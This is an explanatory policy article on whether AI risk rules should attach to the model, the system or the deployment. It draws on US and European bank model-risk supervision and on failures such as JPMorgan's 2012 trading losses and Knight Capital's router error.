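# Should AI risk oversight attach to the model, the deployment or the system?

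## What are the model, the system and the deployment?

Every government rule on building or using AI needs a regulatory target, meaning the thing whose existence, change or use triggers a legal duty. A chatbot, for example, consists of a trained model and the software around it. An organisation uses the chatbot for some purpose, and a different company may have trained the model. Legislators can attach duties to the model, to the whole piece of software, to the particular use, or to the company that trained the model.

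In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe the dispute over whether to regulate models or their uses as central to policy on the most advanced AI, and argue for regulating large developers instead. Bank supervisors have worked on a related problem since 2000, when they began telling banks what counts as a model and how to manage its risk.

### From model to deployment

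An AI model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. The parameters are numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts step by step. The architecture specifies the calculations that use those numbers to turn an input into an output. A model cannot act on the world by itself.

An AI system is one or more models plus the interface, instructions, filters, tools and other parts that let them take inputs and produce outputs. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5 is the model that powered it in early 2023. An AI agent, which uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, is also a system. The European Commission reasons that an agent will usually have some form of interface, which is a system component. It relies on Recital 97 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which says that models are essential components of systems but "do not constitute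 AI systems on their own".

A deployment is an AI system that a particular organisation uses for a particular purpose on particular people. That purpose is called the use case.

A deployment contains a system, and a system contains at least one model. Many companies can build systems around the same model, and many organisations can use the same system.

Suppose a bank licenses a general-purpose model from an outside developer, meaning a model that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and is suitable for many systems. The bank builds three systems around it. Staff use a drafting tool to write letters and internal reports. Customers ask questions in a chat window on the bank's website, which combines the model with standing instructions from the bank, a database of product terms and a filter that blocks certain answers. Loan officers use a third tool, which reads each mortgage application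 and returns a recommendation. The model's parameters are identical in all three systems, but an error in the drafting tool may waste ten minutes of an employee's time, while one in the loan tool may prevent a family from buying a home.

### Trigger, duty-bearer, examination and remedy

Whoever drafts a rule for this bank, or for its supplier, has to settle what triggers the duty, who bears it, what an official or auditor examines, and what a remedy can change. The answers can be at different levels, as in California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on catastrophic risk from the most capable models.

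- **Trigger:** the training of a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning. This is a property of the model.
- **Duty-bearer:** the developer, with heavier duties if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.
- **What officials and the public can examine:** largely the company's own account of its conduct. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, their internal governance, the security of unreleased parameters and the risks of using their own models internally.
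- **Remedy:** for large developers that break these rules, a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The penalty section contains no power to withdraw or alter a model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of design a few months before the governor signed the bill. They separate a rule's trigger from its substance, and note that a rule with a model-based trigger can impose duties across a whole company, including on matters such as insider threats that have little to do with any one model. They still prefer a trigger based on the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. One reason is that drafters of a model-based rule must decide when a changed model becomes a new one. If every small adjustment counts, developers face excessive paperwork, but a looser criterion could miss the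 changes that matter. California's legislators required a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" model, and left large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial.

The remedy is the easiest of the four to overlook, but it has mattered in a few real disputes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Italian data protection authority's 2023 order against ChatGPT. The authority objected, among other things, that OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for using personal data in training. Its order restricted the service in Italy until OpenAI added disclosures and user rights. But training had already shaped the model's parameters, and OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data it had used, so a measure aimed at the system left a complaint about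 the model unresolved.

In the United States, a settlement with the facial recognition company Clearview AI restricted access to its database of faceprints but not to its recognition algorithm, so the company could keep selling the algorithm without the database. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the faceprints as biometric data and barred the company from operating. Sun and colleagues attribute most of this divergence to differences in privacy law, but the American remedy also required lawyers to be able to separate the database from the algorithm.

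In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model. The developers had argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in that model. To decide who bore the duty, the court looked at what they had added, including their safety settings and their changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message).

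### How the terms ran together

Sun and colleagues examined whether existing definitions are clear enough to draw these distinctions reliably. They searched three academic databases for work since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. Across both searches they found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of AI models. The ratio is rough because the totals include some double counting and the academic search covered only work in English. Still, it is plausible that there are more definitions of systems, since policymakers had written about systems for years before anyone proposed separate duties for models.

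Most of the official definitions are based on a scheme from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD adapted it from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which a model is a program's knowledge of how the world works. The model predicts, for example, that food in a closed fridge is going off, and another part of the program decides what to do about it.

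The OECD's experts kept roughly this meaning in 2019. They described a model as an "actionable representation" of a system's external environment, and used a separate term, "operational logic", for the step from inputs to outputs. It was already unclear where a system ended. The experts listed sensors, operational logic and actuators (the parts that act on the environment) as a system's main elements. On a strict reading, a program that calculates credit scores is not an AI system, because it has no actuator. It qualifies only if the bank employee who approves or refuses the loan counts as the actuator, which the experts' diagram allowed.

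In 2022 the OECD simplified the scheme and merged the operational logic and the model under the name "AI model". Its new diagram showed inputs running from the environment straight into the model, while its written definition still called the model a representation. An OECD slide deck from that February, *Classifying AI Systems* (2022), mixes the old and new schemes. It gives the 2019 definition, in which a system turns its perceptions into models, alongside a chart with "AI model" as one of five dimensions for classifying systems. A post by the OECD calls the model "the core of the AI system" and, in the next sentence, a representation of the system's environment. The 2022 text also described models as interacting with environments, which Sun and colleagues reject. In their example of a game-playing AI, the model produces a probability for each possible action and the system carries out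 the action.

The 2024 revision widened the OECD's use of "model" further, to include what some systems learn by trial and error without any internal picture of the world. Sun and colleagues count five different descriptions of a model in that document, from a representation of something to any function that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD acknowledged that interpretations of the word differ, and it expressly left liability aside, which is reasonable in a technical memorandum. EU legislators, whose definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, needed to be more precise because they give providers of models and providers of systems different duties. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (OECD, 2026) maps the commonly cited features of agents onto the OECD's definition of a system.

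California's legislators went furthest in treating a model as a system. They defined an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is nearly the OECD's definition of an AI system. The same law defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties. Under that definition, the developer in the banking example deploys the model by licensing it to the bank, before any customer uses it.

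Companies also use these terms inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" with GPT-4. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also covers product-level safety filtering.

### Which parts belong to the model

Sun and colleagues propose dropping the idea of representation from the definition of a model. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, makes the model represent the text it learned from less accurately, but nobody in the industry thinks this makes it less of a model. They define a model broadly as a computational construct that makes inferences and forms the "reasoning or knowledge core" of a system. Their narrower definition, for practical use with today's neural networks, is "trained parameters and their architecture". A system is one or more models, an interface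 with an environment, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

Under one definition, an element belongs to the model only if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The one exception is architecture, which has no trained parameters but counts as part of the model because the parameters cannot compute anything without it.

| Element | Part of the model? | Reason |
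|---|---|---|
| Weights (the main trained parameters) | Yes | Training sets them |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Yes | A small set of trained parameters attached to the original ones |
| User's prompt | No | Passing input, not a component |
| System prompt | No | Text, not parameters |
| Retrieval database | No | Stored data that the system looks up while running |
| Temperature | No | A setting that affects how the system picks each next word |
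| Filter with hand-written rules | No | No trained parameters |
| Trained filter | Disputed | Trained parameters, but a separate job |

Sun and colleagues likewise assign training data to the scope of the model, because it shapes the parameters, and data retrieved at runtime to that of the system. If the Italian authority had faced one company that trained the model and another that ran the chatbot, it could have used this division to identify which one could do something about the training data.

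Sun and colleagues classify trained filters inconsistently. In their table of results, a filter is part of the model "in some cases", but in their discussion of EU law, output filters and guardrails are system-level components, with no exception for trained ones. Under another of their rules, several trained parts form a single model when they work together on one inference and are not usable for it separately, which is why an adapter belongs to the model it modifies. A classifier that reads the bank chatbot's answers and flags those that look like investment advice makes its own inference, so it is more natural to call it a second model inside the same system.

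The test has limits that matter for regulation. It sorts parts by what they are made of rather than by their effect on risk. AlienChat's developers, for example, changed the app's behaviour a great deal without changing any parameters. The test also doesn't determine when a modified model becomes a new one. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safety guardrails, while a much larger update may change little. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools an agent can call are part of the system.

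### Counting the bank's AI

With these definitions, we can count what a rule would cover in the banking example. In the first column, the bank operates only in Frankfurt. Each of the other columns changes one thing.

| Regulatory target | Frankfurt only | London added | Adapter trained for loans | Fifty such banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that developed the original model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
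| Model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| System | 3 | 3 | 3 | 150 |
| Deployment | 3 | 6 | 3 | 150 |
| Deployment for home loans only | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |

Using the tools in London as well doubles the number of deployments, because the same tools now affect different people under different conditions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses the same two cities to argue that a developer probably cannot predict how the risks of a bank's use of a model will differ between them.

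The last row covers rules for sensitive purposes. One example of high-risk AI in the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* is a system that assesses whether someone can get a loan to buy an apartment. The duties for such systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The drafting tool is not high-risk just because it runs on the same parameters.

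Two of the figures depend on choices the bank makes. The adapter column shows two models because the adapter counts as part of the model, so the loan tool no longer has the same trained parameters as the other tools. A regulator who considers the adapted version a variant of the original would still count one model. The bank could also run all three uses on a single internal platform, with one interface and one set of filters. It would then have one system and three deployments, and under a rule requiring one assessment per system, a single assessment would cover both the letter-writing and the mortgages.

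## How did bank supervisors define and inventory models?

Since 2000, American supervisors have expected banks to keep a catalogue of their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, introduced this expectation after its examiners had seen banks misuse existing models. The OCC's 1997 bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* covers the formulas that banks use to rate loan applicants. Examiners had found banks applying these formulas to products, groups of applicants and regions they weren't developed for, without checking that the formulas still worked.

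The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (OCC 2000-16, 2000) covers computer-based financial models in general. By then the OCC had seen several cases in which decision makers relied on wrong estimates of prices or exposures, or read too much into a model's results, and seriously hurt their bank's reputation and profits. In many more cases, a bank had avoided large losses only by luck. The OCC asked banks for a formal validation policy, reviewers as independent as possible from the people who built the model, and a central catalogue of "models and their applications". The bulletin was still the primary formal guidance on the subject in 2005, according to *Model Governance* (2005), an article from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

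In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced it with joint guidance, which bankers usually call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The FDIC adopted the same text in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. The guidance remained in force until all three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

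### What counted as a model

In the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a model is a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that turns input data into "quantitative estimates" with the help of theory, techniques and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics. The full guidance, which is also the text of the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three components that the OCC had described in 2000:

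- **Input:** delivers data and assumptions to the model. For a credit score, this might be an application form and a credit bureau file.
- **Processing:** turns the inputs into estimates. This is the scoring formula and the code that runs it.
- **Reporting:** turns the estimates into useful business information, such as a screen that shows a loan officer the score and what it means.

This definition is broader than an AI model in the sense of trained parameters and their architecture. A scoring formula's parameters are the points it assigns, and they are only part of the processing component. In AI terms, the data feed and the report would belong to the system. In 2000 the OCC also wrote that the processing component "contains the theoretical model", which puts one model inside another. The 2011 guidance does not treat the larger information systems that carry data to and from a model as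 part of it, but recommends that banks test them too.

The definition depends on the output more than on the input. If a loan officer rates the quality of a company's management from one to five, and a formula combines that rating with others to estimate the chance of default, the whole thing is a model, even if every input is opinion. A paragraph of advice from the same officer to the credit committee is not a model. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's guidance places such "more qualitative approaches" outside its scope but adds that they "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". The guidance does not explain what that process should contain.

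*Model Risk Management* (2021), an OCC handbook for examiners, also gives a spreadsheet that adds up columns as an example of a tool that may fall outside the definition of a model, because its output is certain and not an estimate. Each bank decided for itself whether such tools counted as models. The OCC accepted that controls on tools outside the definition might be "significantly less robust" than those on models, which gave banks a reason to classify narrowly. It still considered an inventory of all quantitative tools to be sound practice.

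Supervisors wanted the list because of model risk, the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The 2011 guidance gives two main causes. The first is error, where a flaw in a model's theory, data or code can make its results inaccurate. The second is misuse, which can happen even when a model is sound and accurate for its original purpose. A bank may deliberately apply a model to a new product, or may misuse it inadvertently because customers have changed and the bank has not updated the model.

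### One scoring model, from purpose to approval

Suppose a bank starts to build a scorecard in 2023 for small-business loans under $250,000. A scorecard gives each applicant points for characteristics such as years in business or past late payments, and a higher total means the applicant is more likely to repay. The bank plans to approve applicants who score at least 200.

Under the 2011 guidance, model development begins with a clear statement of purpose. For a credit scorecard, that purpose determines which past loans are relevant. A borrower's creditworthiness normally becomes apparent only 18 to 24 months after the bank makes the loan, according to the OCC, so developers use data on people who applied two or three years earlier. If lending conditions have changed since then, the scorecard is already partly out of date when the bank starts using it.

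The bank enters the scorecard in its model inventory before anyone has approved it, because supervisors wanted inventories to include models under development. They also wanted recently retired models included. Each business line could keep its own inventory, but somebody had to maintain one for the whole firm. The firm-wide inventory was meant to help the bank see risks that no single entry would reveal, such as several models that depend on the same data.

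The next step is tiering, or sorting models by how much scrutiny they need. The 2011 guidance tells banks to match their effort to a model's complexity and importance, without prescribing tiers, and many banks developed rating schemes to do this. Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian found in *Model risk tiering* that most schemes were points systems or, less often, decision trees. The schemes generally considered both the risk that a model would fail and the impact if it did, based on how the model was built and used. Banks set the thresholds largely by judgement. Global Credit Data's *GCD Model Tiering Survey Results Released* (2024) gives "high", "medium" and "low" relevance as typical labels, and one of its criteria is how much a model's results contribute to the bank's key figures.

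Our scorecard is simple, but the bank will use it to decide thousands of loan applications and so puts it in the high tier. If the bank used the same formula only to choose which businesses get an advertising letter, it could reasonably choose a lower tier.

The scorecard then goes to validators, who should generally be people who did not build it, will not use it and have no stake in whether it passes. Supervisors wanted "effective challenge", which requires people with the skill to find problems, a reason to look for them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. The text that the FDIC adopted divides validation into three elements.

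*Conceptual soundness* concerns the design. The validators check whether the variables make sense, whether the past borrowers resemble the bank's current applicants, and whether a different method would do better. They also change the inputs slightly to see how much the score changes. If one extra year in business moved an applicant from 150 to 230, they would suspect the scorecard was unstable.

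*Ongoing monitoring* starts when the bank first uses the scorecard for real decisions. Staff check that the data are still accurate, that nobody has altered the code without permission, and that the bank is using the scorecard as intended.

*Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what borrowers did. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the bank compares forecasts with results from a period the developers did not use to build the model. Developers can also set aside part of their data for testing, but the supervisors did not accept this as a substitute for back-testing.

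Most of the evidence from monitoring and outcomes therefore arrives after approval. Before approval, the bank relies mainly on the design review and on tests with old data. If the validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the scorecard, or should use it only under tight constraints until it has fixed them. Under the policy the OCC recommended in 2000, the validators document their tests and their reasons for accepting the model, and internal auditors verify that no model goes into use without formal approval. The bank approves the scorecard in March 2024 for new small-business loans of less than $250,000.

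### The inventory record

The OCC handbook lists the information an inventory may include. The record below fills in most of those fields with invented entries for the scorecard.

| Field | Entry | Mainly describes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and version | SB-014, version 1.0 | Model |
| Source | Built in-house | Model |
| Technology | Points formula with 11 variables | Model |
| Inputs | Application form, bank account history, credit bureau score | Model |
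| Dependency | Credit bureau score is itself a vendor model, V-003 | Model |
| Output and intended use | Score from 100 to 300; approve at 200 or above | Both |
| Purpose and products | Rank applicants for new small-business loans under $250,000 | Use |
| Actual usage | About 9,000 applications a year | Use |
| Restrictions | No larger loans; no businesses less than two years old | Use |
| Owner and users | Head of small-business lending; branch loan officers | Use |
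| Type and level of risk | Credit risk; high | Both |
| Known limitations | Development data include no recession | Both |
| Status | In use; approved March 2024 | Oversight |
| Validation | Fit for purpose, February 2024; annual review due March 2025 | Oversight |
| Overlays (manual adjustments to inputs or results) | None | Both |
| Exceptions to policy | None | Oversight |
| Expected to remain valid until | March 2027 | Oversight |

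Several of these entries could change while the formula stayed the same. If the bank began scoring younger businesses, for instance, the recorded restrictions would be wrong, and probably the limitations too, but the identifier, version and technology would still be correct.

### Monitoring, annual review and a new use

In the OCC's example of scorecard monitoring, the data used to develop the scorecard has 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200, but some time later there are only 30. The share of bad accounts at that score has roughly doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%, so the bank may want to raise its cutoff. As long as applicants with higher scores still perform correspondingly better, the scorecard ranks risk as well as it did before, and the OCC would call it a valid predictor. It is worse if the difference in performance between high and low scorers shrinks, because the scorecard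 then separates good applicants from bad ones less well. The bank then has to weigh the extra losses against the cost of replacing the scorecard.

Losses can also rise when a scorecard's predictions are accurate. The OCC had seen this in marketing campaigns. Suppose a bank offers loans to two groups, and its scorecard correctly predicts that 1% of the stronger group and 4% of the weaker group will default. If the bank expects equal numbers from each, it expects a default rate of 2.5%. But weaker borrowers have fewer alternatives and may be keener to accept. If they make up 80% of those who do, the default rate is 3.4%, and a validator who looked only at the scorecard's formula would find no error.

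The bank also tracks overrides, cases where staff depart from the scorecard's result. The OCC measured these separately above and below the cutoff. If 1,000 applicants score below a cutoff of 200 and loan officers approve 80 of them anyway, the low-side override rate is 8%. A high rate may mean that staff are ignoring a good scorecard or that the scorecard omits something they know. Under the 2011 guidance, if overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

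At least once a year, the bank should review whether the scorecard is working as intended and whether the existing validation is still sufficient. Reviewers can affirm the earlier validation without doing a new one. The FDIC text describes a full validation at a fixed interval as generally good practice, and calls for validation whenever the model changes materially.

Suppose that in 2025 the head of small-business lending wants to use the scorecard, with its formula unchanged, for loans of up to $1 million. In 1997 the OCC described almost exactly this case and warned that it might not be a safe and sound practice. But it allowed banks entering a new market to rely on an existing scorecard as a temporary, second-best solution. The bank should first analyse whether the new applicants are likely to resemble those in the original validation. Then, either before the launch or soon after (the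 OCC suggested within three months), it should carry out an analysis similar in scope to the one at implementation. Once it has enough results from the new loans, it should decide whether to build a separate scorecard for them.

By 2006, banks were increasingly using rating and scoring models to measure the risk of whole loan portfolios as well as to decide on individual applications, according to material from a workshop on validating scoring models (OCC, 2006). Some were also preparing to use them to calculate how much capital regulators would require. The OCC concluded that these uses raised model risk and called for a corresponding increase in validation.

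The 2011 guidance does not settle how to inventory the new use for $1 million loans. Any "variation of a model" that warrants a separate validation gets its own entry, with a cross-reference to the others. If the new use counts as a variation, the bank has two entries for one formula. If only a change to the formula counts, it has one entry with a longer list of purposes. The guidance supports validating the new use in either case.

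### A definition based on the model, a test based on the use

The bank regime was a hybrid, like California's frontier AI law, which is triggered at one level and places most of its duties at another. The trigger was the model, since a bank had to decide whether something met the definition before the expectations about inventories and validation applied. The bank that used the model bore the duties, even if someone else had built it.

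Validators examined a model in relation to its purpose. The 2011 guidance describes validation as checking that models perform "in line with their design objectives and business uses". On this approach, a scorecard is valid only for particular uses. It can be valid for small-business loans in one region but unsuitable for larger loans or for another region.

Remedies could change either the model or its use. A bank could rebuild a flawed model, adjust its results, limit what staff used it for or require other evidence alongside it. Weak governance, especially of critical models, may also affect the rating that examiners give a bank's management, according to the FDIC's (2024) manual chapter on credit card scoring models.

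The main advantage of this arrangement was that a bank had a definite list of things to check and still had to consider what each one was for. Its weakness was that a bank classified a tool first, and if the tool was not a model, the bank might never ask whether it suited its use. The OCC partly corrected for this in its 2021 handbook when it discussed AI, some of which produces non-quantitative outputs. It told examiners that risk management should match the risk of the function the AI supports, whether or not the bank classified the AI as a model.

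### Models from outside vendors

Many banks buy their models. A credit bureau score, for example, is a generic model built on data from many lenders, and the bank has no say in which variables it includes. The 2011 guidance required banks to bring purchased models into the same framework as their own, although the process could differ somewhat.

Before buying a model, a bank should require the vendor to explain the product's components, design and intended use, and to provide test results and a clear account of its limitations. If the vendor refuses to reveal the code or other proprietary details, the bank relies more on varying the inputs to see how the output changes and on comparing the results with those of another model. The bank should also document any settings it has customised, compare the model's predictions with its own customers' behaviour, and have a contingency plan in case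 the vendor goes out of business or stops supporting the model.

Under the FDIC text, banks "are expected to validate their own use of vendor products". This division of labour is sensible for a scorecard, because the bank is best placed to know its own borrowers. It also repeats a lot of work. If fifty banks bought the same scorecard, it would appear in fifty inventories, and each bank would have to gather evidence from the same vendor.

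In 2000, the OCC called it a "common misconception" that a vendor product with many satisfied customers hardly needs another check. It reported that banks that applied good validation procedures to vendor models often found material processing errors. Its 2021 handbook says that banks should not take a vendor's own validation reports at face value and should understand what the validator was unable to examine.

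The guidance did not directly bind the vendor. A bank could ask for evidence, negotiate for it in the contract or choose a different product. A small bank dealing with a dominant supplier might have little success with any of these.

### What inspectors found in Europe

American supervisors left most of the validation to the banks. The best evidence of what outside inspectors can find by examining models one at a time comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The ECB must approve these banks' own models before they can use them to calculate how much capital they need.

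The calculation starts from risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's loans and other exposures, adjusted for risk. A model that underestimates risk makes this total too small, so the bank holds too little capital. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors worried that banks' models produced different results for similar risks. The ECB launched a review in 2016 and carried out the inspections between 2017 and 2019.

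According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), inspectors conducted 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and identified more than 5,800 findings (deficiencies that needed attention). About 30% of the findings were in the top two of four severity grades. The table shows how common these high-severity findings were.

| Type of model | What the finding concerned | Investigations with at least one high-severity finding |
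|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and small businesses | Probability of default | 67% |
| Loans to households and small businesses | Share of a loan lost after default | 95% of those that reviewed it |
| Loans to larger companies and banks, and specialised lending | Both of these estimates | 96% |
| Market risk | Method for estimating large trading losses | About 60% |
| Counterparty credit risk | Validation and governance | 60% |

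For household and small-business loans, banks generally knew how to build adequate models, and in more than 70% of investigations inspectors found no severe problem with how banks calculated default rates. But many of the models were poor at separating good borrowers from bad ones. Larger companies rarely default, and some banks struggled to find representative data for them. Inspectors also found weaknesses in the banks' own validation units, which should have caught some of these problems earlier.

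The ECB followed up with 253 formal decisions, including some it was still preparing. It estimated that the resulting limits and model changes would increase the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. The banks' main capital ratio, which is their highest-quality capital divided by all their risk-weighted assets, fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points, with a median of 0.51. For a bank with €14 billion of such capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a fall of 0.71 points would mean the inspectors had found about €5.3 billion of risk-weighted assets that its models had left out.

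These effects are large for models that banks were already using with supervisors' permission, so inspecting each model clearly found things that earlier checks had not. The number of findings probably overstates how badly the banks had done. The ECB acknowledged that some findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently or because guidance had been lacking. For credit risk, it had also deliberately chosen the most important models. The capital figures are more informative, but they measure how far the models fell short of the ECB's requirements, not whether the corrected models predicted losses better.

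Even here, the remedy often applied to how the bank used the model. Of the 253 decisions, 74% contained at least one "limitation", which could bar a bank from using a model for certain portfolios or require it to change particular values or the resulting capital figure. The bank could then keep using the model while repairing it, and more than 40% of the repairs had deadlines of 12 to 18 months. The ECB concluded that banks overall could continue to use their internal models.

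The inspectors had the advantage that all of these models had the same official use, calculating capital requirements, and that detailed rules described what a good calculation looked like. The ECB tended to order a change to the model where the rules were specific, but more often asked for better documentation, analysis or justification where the rules let banks choose a method.

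## What did the bank definition of a model miss?

The 2011 definition covered tools that produce quantitative estimates. Some of the best-documented failures of financial software came from tools outside that definition, but others came from models that a bank had listed, reviewed and approved. A wider definition would help only with the tools the old one left out. The models that banks had already approved needed better checks.

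| Blind spot | Case | Does the 2011 definition cover the tool? | Would a wider definition have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty spreadsheets or code around a model | JPMorgan's trading losses, 2012 | Yes | No |
| Software that estimates nothing | Knight Capital's trading failure, 2012 | Probably not | Perhaps a little |
| Tools of disputed status | Anti-money-laundering monitoring | Each bank decides | It would settle the label but not the quality of testing |
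| A sound model used beyond its purpose | The Gaussian copula, before 2008 | Yes | No |
| Interactions between models | The "flash crash", 2010 | Some of them | No |

### Spreadsheets around an approved model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, according to a US Senate subcommittee's report of March 2013. The value of these contracts depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, made the trades in London. Its positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man who ran them the London Whale.

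The office measured its risk with value at risk (VaR), here an estimate of the most it should expect to lose on 95 out of 100 trading days. A VaR model takes in market data, applies statistics and produces a number, so it meets all the supervisors' definitions of a model. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over the firm-wide limit. Staff in the office thought the existing model was too conservative and were already preparing a new one. According to JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank's independent Model Review Group approved the new model, and the bank temporarily raised the firm-wide limit because it expected VaR to fall. When the office switched models at the end of the month, its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate report.

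The bank's task force published its full findings in January 2013. The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, which staff updated by copying and pasting data, and one of the formulas was wrong. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new values when it should have divided by their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet returned 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5% (10 divided by 105). Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the formula halved every movement and made the market look calmer than it was.

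The error probably doesn't explain the whole fall in VaR, even though both involve a factor of two. The office expected the new method to give lower figures anyway, and the task force could not establish how much the error had contributed. In May the bank went back to the old model, and its figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR rose from $67 million to $129 million.

A wider definition would not have prevented this, because the existing rule clearly applied but was weakly enforced. Nine months before the switch, the Federal Reserve had told banks to validate all of a model's components, including the processing. JPMorgan's reviewers knew about the spreadsheets and had noted that the manual process was prone to error. They approved the model along with a plan for the office to automate the calculation, and nobody checked whether it had.

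The approval process also let the office that had to stay within the limit propose a new way of measuring whether it did, which Forensic Legibility's *Case 088* identifies as the structural problem. The reviewers considered whether the method was defensible but gave too little weight to who would benefit from a lower number. They might have caught the problem by asking what the bank used the model for. A model that determines whether traders must sell needs different safeguards from one that informs a weekly report, even if the formulas are identical.

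### Software that estimates nothing

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error in its order-routing software. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a detailed reconstruction of the failure by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets.

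For each customer order, called a parent order, Knight's router sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. Power Peg, an old function in the router, used a counter of the shares already traded to stop the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

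In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code to them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but this information did not reach the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

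In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones.

None of this involved an estimate. Counting shares is arithmetic, like the calculations in the spreadsheet that the OCC later gave as an example of a tool that may not be a model. The router as a whole might count as a model, because it used the available supply of shares to decide how to split orders. Even then, a validator who examined that method might have approved it, because the fault was an old version of the code on one machine.

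The bank guidance did not apply to Knight anyway, because Knight was a broker. It was subject to a 2010 SEC rule for firms with market access, meaning firms that can send orders directly to exchanges and other trading venues. The rule requires controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC did not need to decide whether the router was a model, because the duty depended on the firm's market access.

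Knight's controls fell short in several places:

- **Router output:** Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and had no procedure for halting a router that behaved abnormally.
- **Financial limits:** the unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not linked the account to any automatic control that could stop new orders.
- **Monitoring:** senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it ran late when trading was heavy.
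- **Warnings:** before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

A broader definition of a model might have put the router in an inventory, and a good inventory might have led someone to delete code that Knight had not used for nine years. An automatic limit on the account would have been more reliable, because it would have stopped the orders whatever their cause, even one nobody had thought to list. The market access rule already required such a limit, so here too the main failure was non-compliance. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

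### Is a money-laundering monitor a model?

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks must have a programme for detecting and reporting signs of money laundering, and many use software to monitor transactions. A simple tool lists every cash deposit above a certain amount. A more elaborate one compares each customer's transfers with those of similar customers and calculates how unusual they are. The elaborate tool is a model under the 2011 definition and the simple one probably isn't, but there are many cases in between. Suppose an analyst studies five years of transactions, concludes that more than seven transfers a week is unusual for a small shop, and writes a rule that flags any small shop above that number. The rule only counts transfers, but its threshold came from a statistical analysis.

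In April 2021, the three federal banking agencies said in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021) that banks did not have to classify any particular system as a model, and called the decision "bank-specific". They gave two examples of things that probably were not models: simple tools that flag transactions based on a single factor, and systems that add up cash transactions across branches for a mandatory report. These might lack one or more of a model's three components. A program that lists large cash deposits, for example, has no processing component as the guidance defines it, because that component must turn inputs into estimates.

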